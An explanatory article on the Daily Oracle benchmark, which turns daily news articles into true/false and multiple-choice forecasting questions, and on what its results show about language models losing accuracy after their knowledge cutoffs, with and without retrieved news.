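# Daily Oracle: Testing Language Models on Forecasting Questions Made from Daily News

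## What Daily Oracle measures and why it uses news

Daily Oracle is a benchmark that tests how well large language models predict news events and how that ability changes as a model ages. Each day, a language model writes questions from that day's articles, and other models try to answer them without seeing the articles. Some are true/false questions, which begin with "Will" and have a yes or no answer, so guessing scores 50%. The rest are multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

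Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren of New York University built the benchmark and described it in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025). They posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in November 2024 and gave a talk on it at "Adaptive Foundation Models", a workshop at that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference. The final version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, another large machine learning conference. New questions are meant to arrive daily. For the paper, Dai and colleagues analysed the questions from January 2020 to December 2024, about 17 per day.

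### How fixed question sets wear out

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, and a fixed list about world events soon stops being useful. Developers train language models on text from the web, so once people have written about an event, the next model's training data will probably contain the answer to any question about it.

A question tests forecasting only if its resolution date falls after the model's knowledge cutoff. The resolution date is the date on which the answer becomes known; in Daily Oracle, this is the publication date of the article behind the question. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the model's developer, the training data contains no further information. Each generation of models has a later cutoff, so a question in a fixed set can stop testing forecasting.

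Before Daily Oracle, other sets of forecasting questions had already become outdated as newer models were trained on later data. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, published Autocast, whose test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. A year later, *AutoCast++* (2023) used the same questions to test a forecasting system but left newer language models out of the comparison because their training data might include the answers, even though those models might well have done better. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, collected new test questions from June 2023 onwards. Within the year, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, noted that the latest models had training cutoffs after those questions too. More recently, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning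 in Forecasting Agents* describes a set of 299 questions from early 2025 that already predates the training cutoffs of most frontier models.

Besides leaked answers, Dai and colleagues set out to fix a second problem with fixed question sets, which is that they usually yield a single score that doesn't show whether performance changes over time. A model that scores 70% overall might have scored 80% on events from 2020 and 60% on events from 2024, or 70% throughout. Daily Oracle measures temporal generalization, or how well a model performs on material from after its training period. This requires many similar questions for every month, both before and after the training cutoff, which daily news can provide.

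A model's cutoff date is approximate. Karger and colleagues point out that developers' dates are often estimates, and that the later stages of training can add newer information. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, cautiously use a model's release date instead, which means ignoring the months between the end of training and release. Dai and colleagues use the developers' dates, and list the cutoff as unknown for three of their eight models.

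### Recall, forecasting and reading comprehension

An invented example shows why the dates matter. Suppose a newspaper reports on 14 June 2023 that dockworkers in the town of Port Ellery have ended their strike. The question is "Will the Port Ellery dockworkers end their strike by 14 June 2023?" Model A's knowledge cutoff is in December 2022, before the strike began, and Model B's is in December 2023.

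If Model B answers "yes", it may be recalling the settlement from its training data. It may also be guessing, since training data contains little about a small strike and a cutoff date doesn't guarantee that the data covers any particular event. Model A has no text about the settlement to draw on, so it has to forecast from general patterns, such as how long dock strikes tend to last.

So far, both models have been in the closed-book setting, where they see only the question. In the retrieval setting, a search adds older news articles, so Model A might get a report from 5 June that talks have resumed. It still has to forecast, but with better information. If either model gets the 14 June article, which contains the answer, the task becomes reading comprehension, and a wrong answer means the model failed to extract a fact from the text. Daily Oracle includes all three settings.

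A model's accuracy on questions from before its knowledge cutoff is largely a measure of recall, while its accuracy on later questions measures forecasting. The plain-language summary of *Are LLMs Prescient?* gives an overall fall in accuracy from 2020 to 2024 of about 22% on true/false questions and 11% on multiple-choice questions. These figures combine recall and forecasting.

### From predicting words to answering questions

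The idea of measuring how models age is older than Daily Oracle. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, coined the sense of "temporal generalization" that matters here and measured it by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came. For a text of N words,

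$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design and the same amount of text. In each pair, one model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on held-out documents from those two years. On a large collection of English news, the outdated model had a perplexity of 21.33, 16% worse than the other model's 18.38. The gap was about 6% on a smaller news collection and about 8% on abstracts of scientific papers. The gap widened for documents written longer after the outdated model's training data ended. A model 60% larger did better overall, but its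 performance worsened just as fast on later documents.

It is hard to tell what a 16% rise in perplexity means for someone asking a model a question, as Lazaridou and colleagues noted. They added a test of 438 questions about who held which government office in 2019, and accuracy fell sharply as the training data got older. But in a reading test on 2009 news, a model with data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one with data up to the end of 2009. Dai and colleagues later reported that most of their models got worse over time even when given the article. The two reading results don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier test covered a gap of one year and the later one a span of five.

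Perplexity also has the practical drawback that computing it requires the model's internal probabilities. Zhu and colleagues note that companies often do not expose these for their commercial models. Accuracy can be measured from the model's answers alone, and Dai and colleagues wanted a test that asked questions about events and scored the answers by accuracy.

### Earlier forecasting sets

By 2024 there were several collections of forecasting questions for machines, which differed mainly in who wrote the questions. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to read news articles from 2019 and write 10,392 questions that would have been forecasts before the articles came out. Each question had a date, and models could read only articles from before that date. Daily Oracle keeps much of this design, including the yes/no and four-option formats. Zou and colleagues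 complained that a high percentage of ForecastQA's questions were nonsensical or ambiguous, and quoted "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?"

Autocast took its 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, where participants give probabilities for future events and organisers score them afterwards. Tournament questions come with background and precise terms for deciding the answer. They also come with human forecasts to compare models against, which Daily Oracle lacks.

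In *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write forecasting questions from news about the Middle East. They grouped articles into stories lasting between five days and a month, generated questions from a story's last day, and let the tested models read articles from the earlier days. Dai and colleagues adapted their question-writing prompts from this work. The resulting dataset, TLB-forecast, is part of a larger benchmark built from the same news. It has about 6,600 questions, but the set is fixed and covers only one region.

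Two other projects from 2024 add new questions over time. FreshBench, by Zhu and colleagues, draws on questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. ForecastBench, by Karger and colleagues, has the strongest protection against leakage. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists ForecastBench as continuously updated.

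A benchmark that waits for future events and starts in 2024 cannot test a model on events from 2020, so it cannot compare the model's performance on years its training data covers with its performance on years it doesn't. Daily Oracle allows this comparison because a language model can write its questions from archived news for any past day. Those questions are backtests, which test forecasting on events whose outcomes were already known when the questions were written.

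### Why news and not forecasting platforms

Zou, Halawi and Karger had used questions from forecasting platforms. Dai and colleagues explain why they did not by citing the collection of Halawi and colleagues, who had pooled questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Dai and colleagues counted 50,343 raw questions in it, of which 21,149 had resolved.

Dai and colleagues read a random sample of 50 raw questions and judged only 28% to be well defined. Another 26% had no clear time frame, such as "Will Jamaica beat Mexico?" A further 26% were ill-defined in other ways, and 20% were personal, including one about the asker's own chess rating. Halawi and colleagues' own filter kept 5,516 questions, about 32% of the resolved true/false ones, which Dai and colleagues take as agreement with their 28% estimate.

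The agreement is looser than it looks, because with 14 good questions out of 50 (28%), the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. The filter used by Halawi and colleagues also removed clear questions on Manifold and Polymarket if they had few forecasts or little trading. The sample is fair evidence only about a raw pool where anyone can ask anything, not about platforms with editors. On Metaculus, which has editors, about 8% of questions are annulled for ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch, a group that builds AI forecasters.

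The stronger reason to use news is that it yields more questions. Before October 2022, the pool averaged about 40 questions a month, or 26 after filtering. With 26 yes/no questions, chance alone moves a month's accuracy by about ten percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a decline of a few points a year. Daily Oracle has over 500 questions a month across its two formats.

Dai and colleagues also ran the comparison on the true/false questions that resolved from January 2020 onwards. More than 60% had the answer "no", so they balanced the set to prevent a model from scoring well by always answering "no". This left 12,438 raw questions and 3,232 filtered ones, which models answered closed-book. Accuracy varied from month to month in both sets, with no clear trend. The raw set was about as large as the 13,744 questions they report for Daily Oracle in the comparison, so total size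 cannot explain the lack of a trend. They attribute it to the quality of the questions, the small number of questions in the early years, and a changing mix of sources and topics, with more sport in the later period. Halawi and colleagues had also seen the mix change, with over 80% of the questions since June 2023 coming from Manifold and Polymarket. If the questions from 2023 differ in kind from those from 2020, a change in accuracy may have little to do with the age of the model.

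This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the missing trend counts against the platform questions only if there is a trend to find. A jagged, flat line could mean that noise hid a decline, or that models barely declined on questions of this type, which people wrote before anyone knew the outcome. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

*Daily Oracle: Testing Language Models on Forecasting Questions Made from Daily News* does not claim that "LLM-generated questions are of inherently higher quality". It says that its questions are better suited to studying trends because their style is uniform, the mix of topics stays fairly stable, and the supply does not depend on people continuing to submit good questions to a website. Later work has given a more favorable assessment of the quality of machine-written questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and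 Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and estimated that about 96% were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus. But those agents wrote about future events, and the same system determined the answers several months later. Daily Oracle's model can see the outcome when it writes a question, which is the feature that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) singles out for criticism.

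## How a day's news becomes a set of questions

Dai and colleagues give the question-writing model detailed prompts so that the wording of a question doesn't reveal the event's outcome. For the same reason, a second model scores the finished questions and rejects the weaker ones. The process runs automatically.

### Choosing six articles

Dai and colleagues take articles from Common Crawl News, a public archive of news pages, updated daily, and from their own daily scraping. They keep English-language articles from five American outlets: CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. This gave them 1,246,973 articles from January 2019 to December 2024, or about 570 a day. They write questions only from articles published since the start of 2020, and use the 2019 articles as background reading in the retrieval setting.

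Budget limits hold them to six articles a day, about 1% of the supply. They pick three at random and take the other three from the day's biggest stories. To find those stories, a program first turns each article into a list of word weights, using a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its usual form, the weight of a word *w* in an article *d* is

$$\text{weight}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

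where tf is the number of times the word appears in the article, N is the number of articles in the collection, and df is the number of those articles that contain the word. "Said" appears in almost every news article, so its weight is close to zero. "Rideshare" appears in few, so an article that uses it often gives it a high weight. Two articles with high weights on the same words are probably about the same thing.

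A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups similar articles. It starts a group with an article that has enough close neighbours, adds those neighbours, and repeats this for each added article that also has enough. Articles with few neighbours remain outside every group. This suits news because nobody has to decide in advance how many stories a day will contain. Adding neighbours of neighbours can join articles that have little in common, so Dai and colleagues discard groups whose members are, on average, dissimilar. They treat the three largest remaining groups as the day's hot topics and pick one article at random from each.

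### From the rideshare deal to four options

One article for 6 May 2024 reported that Democratic leaders in Minnesota's legislature had reached a compromise with the Minneapolis City Council that would set minimum pay for rideshare drivers at $1.27 per mile and 49 cents per minute. The city had earlier passed a rate of $1.40 per mile. Uber and Lyft, which had no part in the negotiations, rejected the compromise and said they would leave the market if it became law.

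GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, first summarised each article in a paragraph and then reduced it to one key point, which had to be an event that was new on the publication date. If an article was an advertisement or only discussed ongoing topics, the model had to answer that there was no new event, and the article was discarded. The event had to be new because Dai and colleagues use the publication date as the question's resolution date, which would be wrong for something that happened a month before the article appeared.

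GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's stronger model, then wrote the questions. It received the article, its date and the key point, along with an instruction to imagine testing people from a week or a month earlier. It had to write four questions with answers:

- a true/false question with the answer "yes";
- a true/false question with the answer "no";
- two questions for the multiple-choice format, with openings such as "What will", "Who will" or "How many will".

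One question from the Minnesota article asks how Uber and Lyft will respond if the proposed regulations become law by May 2024. The correct answer is that they will plan to leave the market. In a separate step, GPT-4 was given the article again, along with the question and answer, and told to write three distractors that were plausible but definitely wrong. It wrote that the companies would stay and adjust their prices, collaborate on an alternative kind of service, or reduce their services without leaving.

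Mixtral-8x7B, one of the eight models Dai and colleagues tested, wrongly chose reduced services in the closed-book setting, with the explanation that leaving altogether would be a drastic first response. It chose correctly in the retrieval setting, where it received five older articles under a retrieval cutoff of 1 March 2024, and also when it was given the source article.

Much of the answer was already public in the older articles. One headline from May 2023 was about Uber threatening to cut most of its service in Minnesota over a minimum pay law, and another from the same day was about the governor vetoing a pay bill after Uber threatened to leave the state. A careful reader could have predicted the response in 2024, though the first headline also fits the "reduced services" distractor. The correct answer records what the companies said they would do, and one of the negotiators points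 out in the source article that they had made similar threats elsewhere and then stayed.

### What the prompts rule out

The prompts include examples of bad questions, with reasons for avoiding them. Most mention a fact that first became known on the day of publication. In one example, American road safety officials had told the owners of nearly 84,000 older Nissans to stop driving them because of dangerous air bags. The model must not generate a question about whether owners will follow this advice, because someone a week earlier would not have known about it. It also must not generate a question about the golfer Lexi Thompson's ranking when she announces her retirement, because the question reveals that she will retire.

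A single word in a question can reveal that an event has already happened. In an example about North Korea sending balloons full of rubbish to South Korea, the prompt forbids asking whether North Korea will "continue" to do so. The suggested question is about how North Korea will retaliate against South Korean activists who send materials north. The prompt also forbids starting a question with "How will" or "Why will", since these openings similarly imply that the event has occurred.

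Each question also needs a definite date, such as "by May 2024" rather than "in the upcoming years." The model must use names instead of pronouns, keep answers short, and avoid questions that need calculation or a lot of world knowledge.

These rules prevent a question from stating the news outright, but a question can follow them and still hint at what happened. One example in the prompt is based on the discovery at Pompeii of violent scenes drawn by children. Asking about the "newly discovered" sketches is given as a mistake, and asking whether such sketches will be discovered there by May 2024 is given as the correct version. Few people would think to ask that unless someone had just found some. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds this problem throughout the dataset.

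### Seven criteria and a pass mark of 13

GPT-3.5 then scored every question and answer against the article, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven criteria:

- **Correctness.** The article must show that the answer is certainly right.
- **Not answerable before publication.** Someone with access to all earlier news could guess the answer but not know it. A question about one of Thompson's career highlights gets zero, because her tournament wins were already on record.
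- **No leaked information.** The question must not contain anything that first became known on the publication date.
- **Objectivity.** The answer must rest on facts and not on the writer's opinions.
- **A clear date.** "Starting in July" gets zero because it lacks a year.
- **Public interest.** Whether a London museum's exhibition will include both midcentury and contemporary works gets zero.
- **An answer that isn't obvious.** One zero-point example asks what New York officials will do to keep a cricket tournament safe after terrorist threats, and the answer is that they will increase safety precautions.

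Each question is scored 0, 1 or 2 on seven criteria and needs at least 13 of the 14 possible points to pass. It can therefore lose only one point, so a 0 on any criterion or a 1 on two of them is enough for rejection.

A question can lose only one point and still pass the filter, but it can lose that point on any criterion. The scoring instructions give 1 point for correctness to an answer with "minor inaccuracies or missing details", so a question with such an answer can still enter the dataset if it gets full marks on everything else.

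GPT-3.5 also probably could not tell whether earlier news had already answered a question. It had only the source article, no search tool, and a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so for most of the period it had no record of what newspapers had reported in the preceding weeks. One of Dai and colleagues' sample questions is how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024". Astronomers calculate eclipse paths years ahead, so anyone could have looked up the answer long before the article appeared.

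### How many questions survive

Six articles with four questions each make at most 24 questions a day. The dataset has about 17.2 a day on average, or 72% of that maximum. The shortfall includes questions the filter rejected and questions never written because an article had no new event. For 2020 to 2024, Dai and colleagues collected 31,510 questions in all, of which 16,783 are true/false and 14,727 are multiple-choice.

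The questions cover politics, business, sport, science, the arts and other subjects. Among the multiple-choice questions up to September 2024, 26.9% began with "What will", 21.0% with "Who will" and 18.4% with a phrase such as "Which team will". Subjects tend to recur. Dai and colleagues found that a word's chance of appearing on a given day rose almost linearly with how often it had appeared over the previous 100 days, both in article titles and in the questions. Old training data will therefore often include something about the subject of a new question, even if it includes nothing about the event.

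GPT-4 was instructed to write equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, but the published set isn't quite balanced. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the released questions, and 53.4% of its true/false questions up to the end of 2023 had the answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get that share right. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, the filter must have rejected "no" questions somewhat more often than "yes" questions.

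### What four human annotators found

To check the filter, Dai and colleagues had four people score 60 randomly chosen questions, half of each format, with the same instructions as the model. They measured how far the annotators agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if the annotators gave the same mix of scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Dai and colleagues also counted how often the filter's score exactly matched the annotators' consensus score.

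| Criterion | Kappa among annotators | Filter matched the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.11 | 96.67% |
| Not answerable before publication | 0.02 | 83.33% |
| No leaked information | 0.33 | 86.67% |
| Objectivity | 0.66 | 98.33% |
| A clear date | 0.21 | 90.00% |
| Public interest | 0.18 | 88.33% |
| An answer that isn't obvious | 0.29 | 83.33% |
| Average | 0.26 | 89.52% |

An average kappa of 0.26 counts as "fair" agreement on the usual scale, but kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if nearly all the scores are the same. For example, if 95% of all scores are 2s and the rest are 1s, two annotators would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement rate of 91% would give a kappa of only about 0.05. This may explain the low value for correctness, where the filter matched the consensus on 58 of the 60 questions.

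The kappa of 0.02 is harder to dismiss, because the filter also differed from the consensus on ten of the 60 questions. A question tests forecasting only if its answer couldn't be known before publication, and the annotators agreed on this hardly more than chance would predict. The wording of the scale probably contributed to the disagreement. A question gets 2 points if people could only guess the answer beforehand, and 1 if they could have "somewhat predicted" it without complete certainty. The Minnesota question could plausibly get either score. To be sure that a question deserved more than zero, an annotator would have to search all the earlier news.

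The annotators and the filter agreed on whether to accept a question in 85% of cases, or 51 of 60. Dai and colleagues say the sample came from Daily Oracle itself, which suggests that all 60 questions had already passed the filter. If so, the annotators would have rejected nine of them, and with a sample this small, the true share of unacceptable questions could be from about 8% to 26%. The average match of 89.52% would also be less impressive, because every question that passes has at least six 2s among its seven scores, so an annotator who gave 2 points to everything would match the filter at least 86% of the time.

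### Updates since 2024

The same programs run on each day's articles to add that day's questions. The models they use have changed once, in October 2024, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 for writing questions and distractors, and GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-3.5 for summarizing and filtering. Dai and colleagues warn that an outdated question-writing model could make the benchmark less reliable in the long run, so keeping it current includes occasional upgrades. But an upgrade can also make the questions easier or harder, which complicates comparing scores from before and after the change.

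The mix of questions changed. The first version of the paper lists 16,082 true/false and 13,906 multiple-choice questions up to the end of September 2024. If Dai and colleagues carried those over unchanged, the last three months of the year added 701 true/false and 821 multiple-choice questions, so true/false questions fell from about 9.3 a day to 7.6, while multiple-choice questions rose from 8.0 to 8.9. Since the writer and the filter changed together, it's impossible to tell from these counts which was responsible.

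It is less clear how current the benchmark is now. On 20 May 2026, the project page of Dai and colleagues still described Daily Oracle as updated daily and had a browser for the questions, but it didn't give the date of the newest question and listed only the models from the paper. Öncel and colleagues had questions up to June 2025, 18,317 of them true/false and 16,486 multiple-choice. That is about 3,300 more than the paper analysed, or roughly 18 for each day of the first half of 2025, so the updates continued at the usual rate until at least June 2025.

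Öncel and colleagues also tested newer models than the original eight, including versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, to see whether further training on recent web pages would update their knowledge. In the main experiment, this training improved five of six models' results on questions from after their original knowledge cutoff. All of these models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. For two more tests, the group used the same procedure to write questions from web pages it had chosen itself, including some published after its training data ended.

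## How models with different knowledge cutoffs compared

Dai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on the questions. The three commercial models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other five, which anyone could download, were Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B, and Mistral's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. All eight are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models forecast.

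In the closed-book setting, all eight models lost accuracy on both question types. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, a drop of 13.9 percentage points, or 21.55% of the starting value. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a drop of 6.6 points, or 11.33%. The relative figures understate the true/false loss because guessing already scores 50%. The average model's lead over guessing shrank from almost 15 points to less than one on true/false questions, and from 33 points to 27 on multiple choice.

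The table uses the first version of the paper, whose questions end in September 2024. The yearly changes are relative, so a change of −10% would take a model from 60% to 54%.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | True/false, 2020 → 2024 | Yearly change before / after cutoff | Multiple choice, 2020 → 2024 | Yearly change before / after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Jul 2024 | 58.7% → 55.9% | −1.4% / −5.3% | 47.9% → 43.7% | −4.5% / −2.3% |
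| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 81.2% → 66.3% | −4.8% / −12.0% | 76.9% → 61.8% | −6.3% / −12.8% |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 69.7% → 57.9% | −5.8% / −2.0% | 70.6% → 51.0% | −4.2% / −18.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mar 2023 | 65.1% → 56.4% | −2.0% / −6.5% | 52.4% → 46.0% | −2.2% / −1.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | 62.9% → 57.8% | −4.3% / −3.4% | 50.3% → 42.3% | +0.1% / −0.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Unknown | 62.4% → 53.1% | – | 55.3% → 47.9% | – |
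| Mixtral-8x7B | Unknown | 57.8% → 36.3% | – | 57.4% → 45.1% | – |
| Mistral-7B | Unknown | 57.6% → 41.9% | – | 50.1% → 44.1% | – |

### Before and after the cutoff

If models do worse on later questions because their training data covers fewer of the relevant events, their accuracy should fall faster after their knowledge cutoff. Dai and colleagues report this pattern in many models. The most striking example is GPT-4, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4.23% per year before its cutoff and 18.54% per year after it, according to the final version of the paper.

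Five models have a known cutoff, which gives ten pairs of model and question type. The decline is steeper after the cutoff in six pairs: Claude on both types, Llama and Gemma on true/false, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple choice. It is less steep in the other four. GPT-3.5 barely qualifies for the first group, since its yearly change went from slightly above zero before the cutoff to slightly below zero after it.

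Some of these figures rest on very little data. In the first version, the questions ended two months after Gemma's cutoff and five months after Claude's, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge is too short for a thorough analysis. GPT-3.5 had three years of later questions, but its after-cutoff change of −0.5% a year is odd, because its average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 50.4% in 2021 to 44.4% in 2022, the first full year after its cutoff. That is a relative drop of 12%.

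Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative because a harder batch of questions should lower both models' accuracy. Claude led GPT-4 on multiple choice by six to eight points in each year from 2020 to 2022. GPT-4's knowledge cutoff passed in 2023 but Claude's did not, and the lead grew to 13 points. Claude's cutoff passed in 2024, and the lead shrank to 11. This fits the idea that accuracy drops after a model's knowledge cutoff. On true/false questions, however, Claude's lead shrank in 2023, from 18 points to 14.

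Accuracy began to fall well before the cutoff, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Claude's multiple-choice accuracy dropped from 77.7% in 2021 to 69.4% in 2023, all before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues attribute this earlier decline to thinner coverage of recent news in the training data. This is plausible because people keep writing about an event for years.

Daily Oracle also suggests that Gemma declined least because it had the latest cutoff. But Gemma was the smallest of the eight models, and its accuracy on true/false questions began less than nine points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. GPT-3.5 had the second-smallest yearly decline on those questions despite having the earliest known cutoff.

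### Refusals

On true/false questions in 2024, Mixtral scored 36.3% and Mistral-7B 41.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because both often refused to answer. Dai and colleagues prompted the models to give a definite answer and avoid responses such as "I cannot predict the future", and they counted every refusal as wrong. If at least half of the answers Mixtral did give were right, it must have refused more than a quarter of the true/false questions that year.

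Refusals became more common on later questions, which explains part of the measured decline in accuracy. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy still falls when they leave refusals out. The other six models' average accuracy on true/false questions also fell, from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.9% in the first nine months of 2024. This drop of nearly nine points compares with about 11 for all eight models.

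### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Comparing results from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff also depends on the stated cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, not as guarantees for forecasting tests.

*Pitfalls* gives the example of a version of GPT-4o, which was not among the eight models. The model gave October 2023 as its cutoff and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it described their meeting on 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past October, although newspapers were already discussing a possible visit that month and the date could have been a guess. *Pitfalls* recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff before treating questions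 as forecasts.

For two of the eight models there are direct measurements. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news from 2021 to 2025, such as the exact date of a celebrity's death. They then ran an algorithm that finds the dates at which the quality of the answers drops. They tested the same versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 as Dai and colleagues:

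- Claude's answers got worse in September 2023 and again in March 2024. Its stated cutoff is April 2024.
- GPT-3.5's answers got worse in September 2021, its stated cutoff, and again in April 2022.

GPT-3.5 therefore probably had some knowledge of events from the first months of its supposed forecasting period. Claude's knowledge of the last six months before its cutoff was limited.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' financial knowledge extends, using 9,000 questions about facts from January 2023 to September 2026. The knowledge cutoffs it found for Claude and Gemini models were close to the stated ones. An error of a few months in a cutoff hardly affects Daily Oracle's five-year trend, but it matters a great deal for Claude and Gemma, which had only a few months of questions after their cutoffs.

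### How three more months halved the multiple-choice decline

The first version of the paper, whose last questions were from September 2024, reported that accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 23.26%, from 58.30% to 44.74%. The final version added questions from October to December and reported a fall of 11.33%. The fall on true/false questions changed little, from 20.14% in the first version to 21.55% in the final one.

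Neither version gives separate averages for the added months. They follow from the 2024 averages in the two versions, if the results for the earlier months stayed the same:

$$\text{October to December} = 4\times(\text{full year}) - 3\times(\text{January to September})$$

By this arithmetic, the eight models' average on multiple-choice questions rose from about 47.7% in the first nine months of 2024 to about 49.6% in the last three. On true/false questions, it fell from about 53.2% to about 50.4%. The last three months contain only around 700 to 800 questions of each type, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance.

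They could also come from changes in the questions. Newer models began writing and filtering the questions in October 2024, and the final version added articles the group had scraped itself to those from Common Crawl News. The paper doesn't show whether either change affected the scores.

The multiple-choice average rose by only two points, so most of the change in the headline figure must come from something else. That figure compares only the two ends of the period. The first version ended three points below the average for January to September, and the final version ended two points above the average for October to December. Comparing all of 2020 with all of 2024 gives a steadier result, a fall of about 12 points on true/false questions and 9 on multiple choice.

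### Adding older news

In the retrieval setting, each question comes with five older news articles. A standard search method called BM25 picks them by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the length of the article. The model sees up to 512 words of each. The search covers articles from January 2019 up to a limit:

$$\text{latest date} = \min(\text{day before the resolution date},\ \text{retrieval cutoff})$$

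With a retrieval cutoff of 1 March 2024, a question that resolves in January 2024 can come with news from the day before, while the newest available news for one that resolves in September 2024 is at least six months old.

This design avoids a common leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that web search results reflect later knowledge even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had little to do with politics until 2021. BM25 only counts words, so it can't favour articles because they became important later. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also uses Common Crawl News instead of search engines, because the monthly snapshots don't change.

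A smaller leak is possible when there is no earlier retrieval cutoff, because articles often report events from the day before. For example, the prompt for summarising articles includes a story dated 29 May 2024 about a record temperature in Delhi on 28 May. If another outlet reported the record on the 28th, the search could find that article, and the model would only have to read the answer.

The results were mixed:

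- **Mixtral** did better on true/false questions as the retrieval cutoff moved closer to the resolution date. Its accuracy usually dropped just after each retrieval cutoff, when the news started to age.
- **Llama-3-8B** sometimes did worse on multiple choice than with no articles at all, when the retrieval cutoff was earlier than its own knowledge cutoff. With retrieval cutoffs in September 2023 and March 2024, both after its knowledge cutoff, it gained clearly.
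- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** did worse with articles than without them.

Dai and colleagues think Claude already knew enough about world events for the articles to add little. That would explain why the articles didn't help, but not why Claude did worse with them. Claude may have remembered many of the outcomes, and articles from before the events may have drawn it towards what people expected at the time. The downward trend remained in this setting with every retrieval cutoff they used.

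Later studies also found that news can make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from prediction markets, with and without ten news snippets. Averaged over the four models, the snippets raised accuracy on finance questions from 47% to 59% and lowered it on entertainment questions from 63% to 49%. Average accuracy across all six subjects fell only slightly, from 64% to 62%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the figures for individual subjects are rough.

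The paper's examples show how news can mislead a model. One question asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that opens applications every spring. When a search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model switched to the wrong answer. In other cases, models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest headlines.

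Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured a more systematic effect in two small models on 500 ForecastBench questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Adding news worsened the score from 0.159 to 0.250 for one model and from 0.192 to 0.226 for the other. Both models became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but their scores worsened because news raised their forecasts overall. The first model's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened.

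### Giving models the source article

When given the source article, most models scored around 90%, which shows that the articles contain the answers. GPT-3.5 did much worse, especially on true/false questions. Dai and colleagues say it might have improved if they had asked it to reason step by step, but they kept the same prompt for every model. Because of this result and the cost, they left GPT-3.5 out of the retrieval test.

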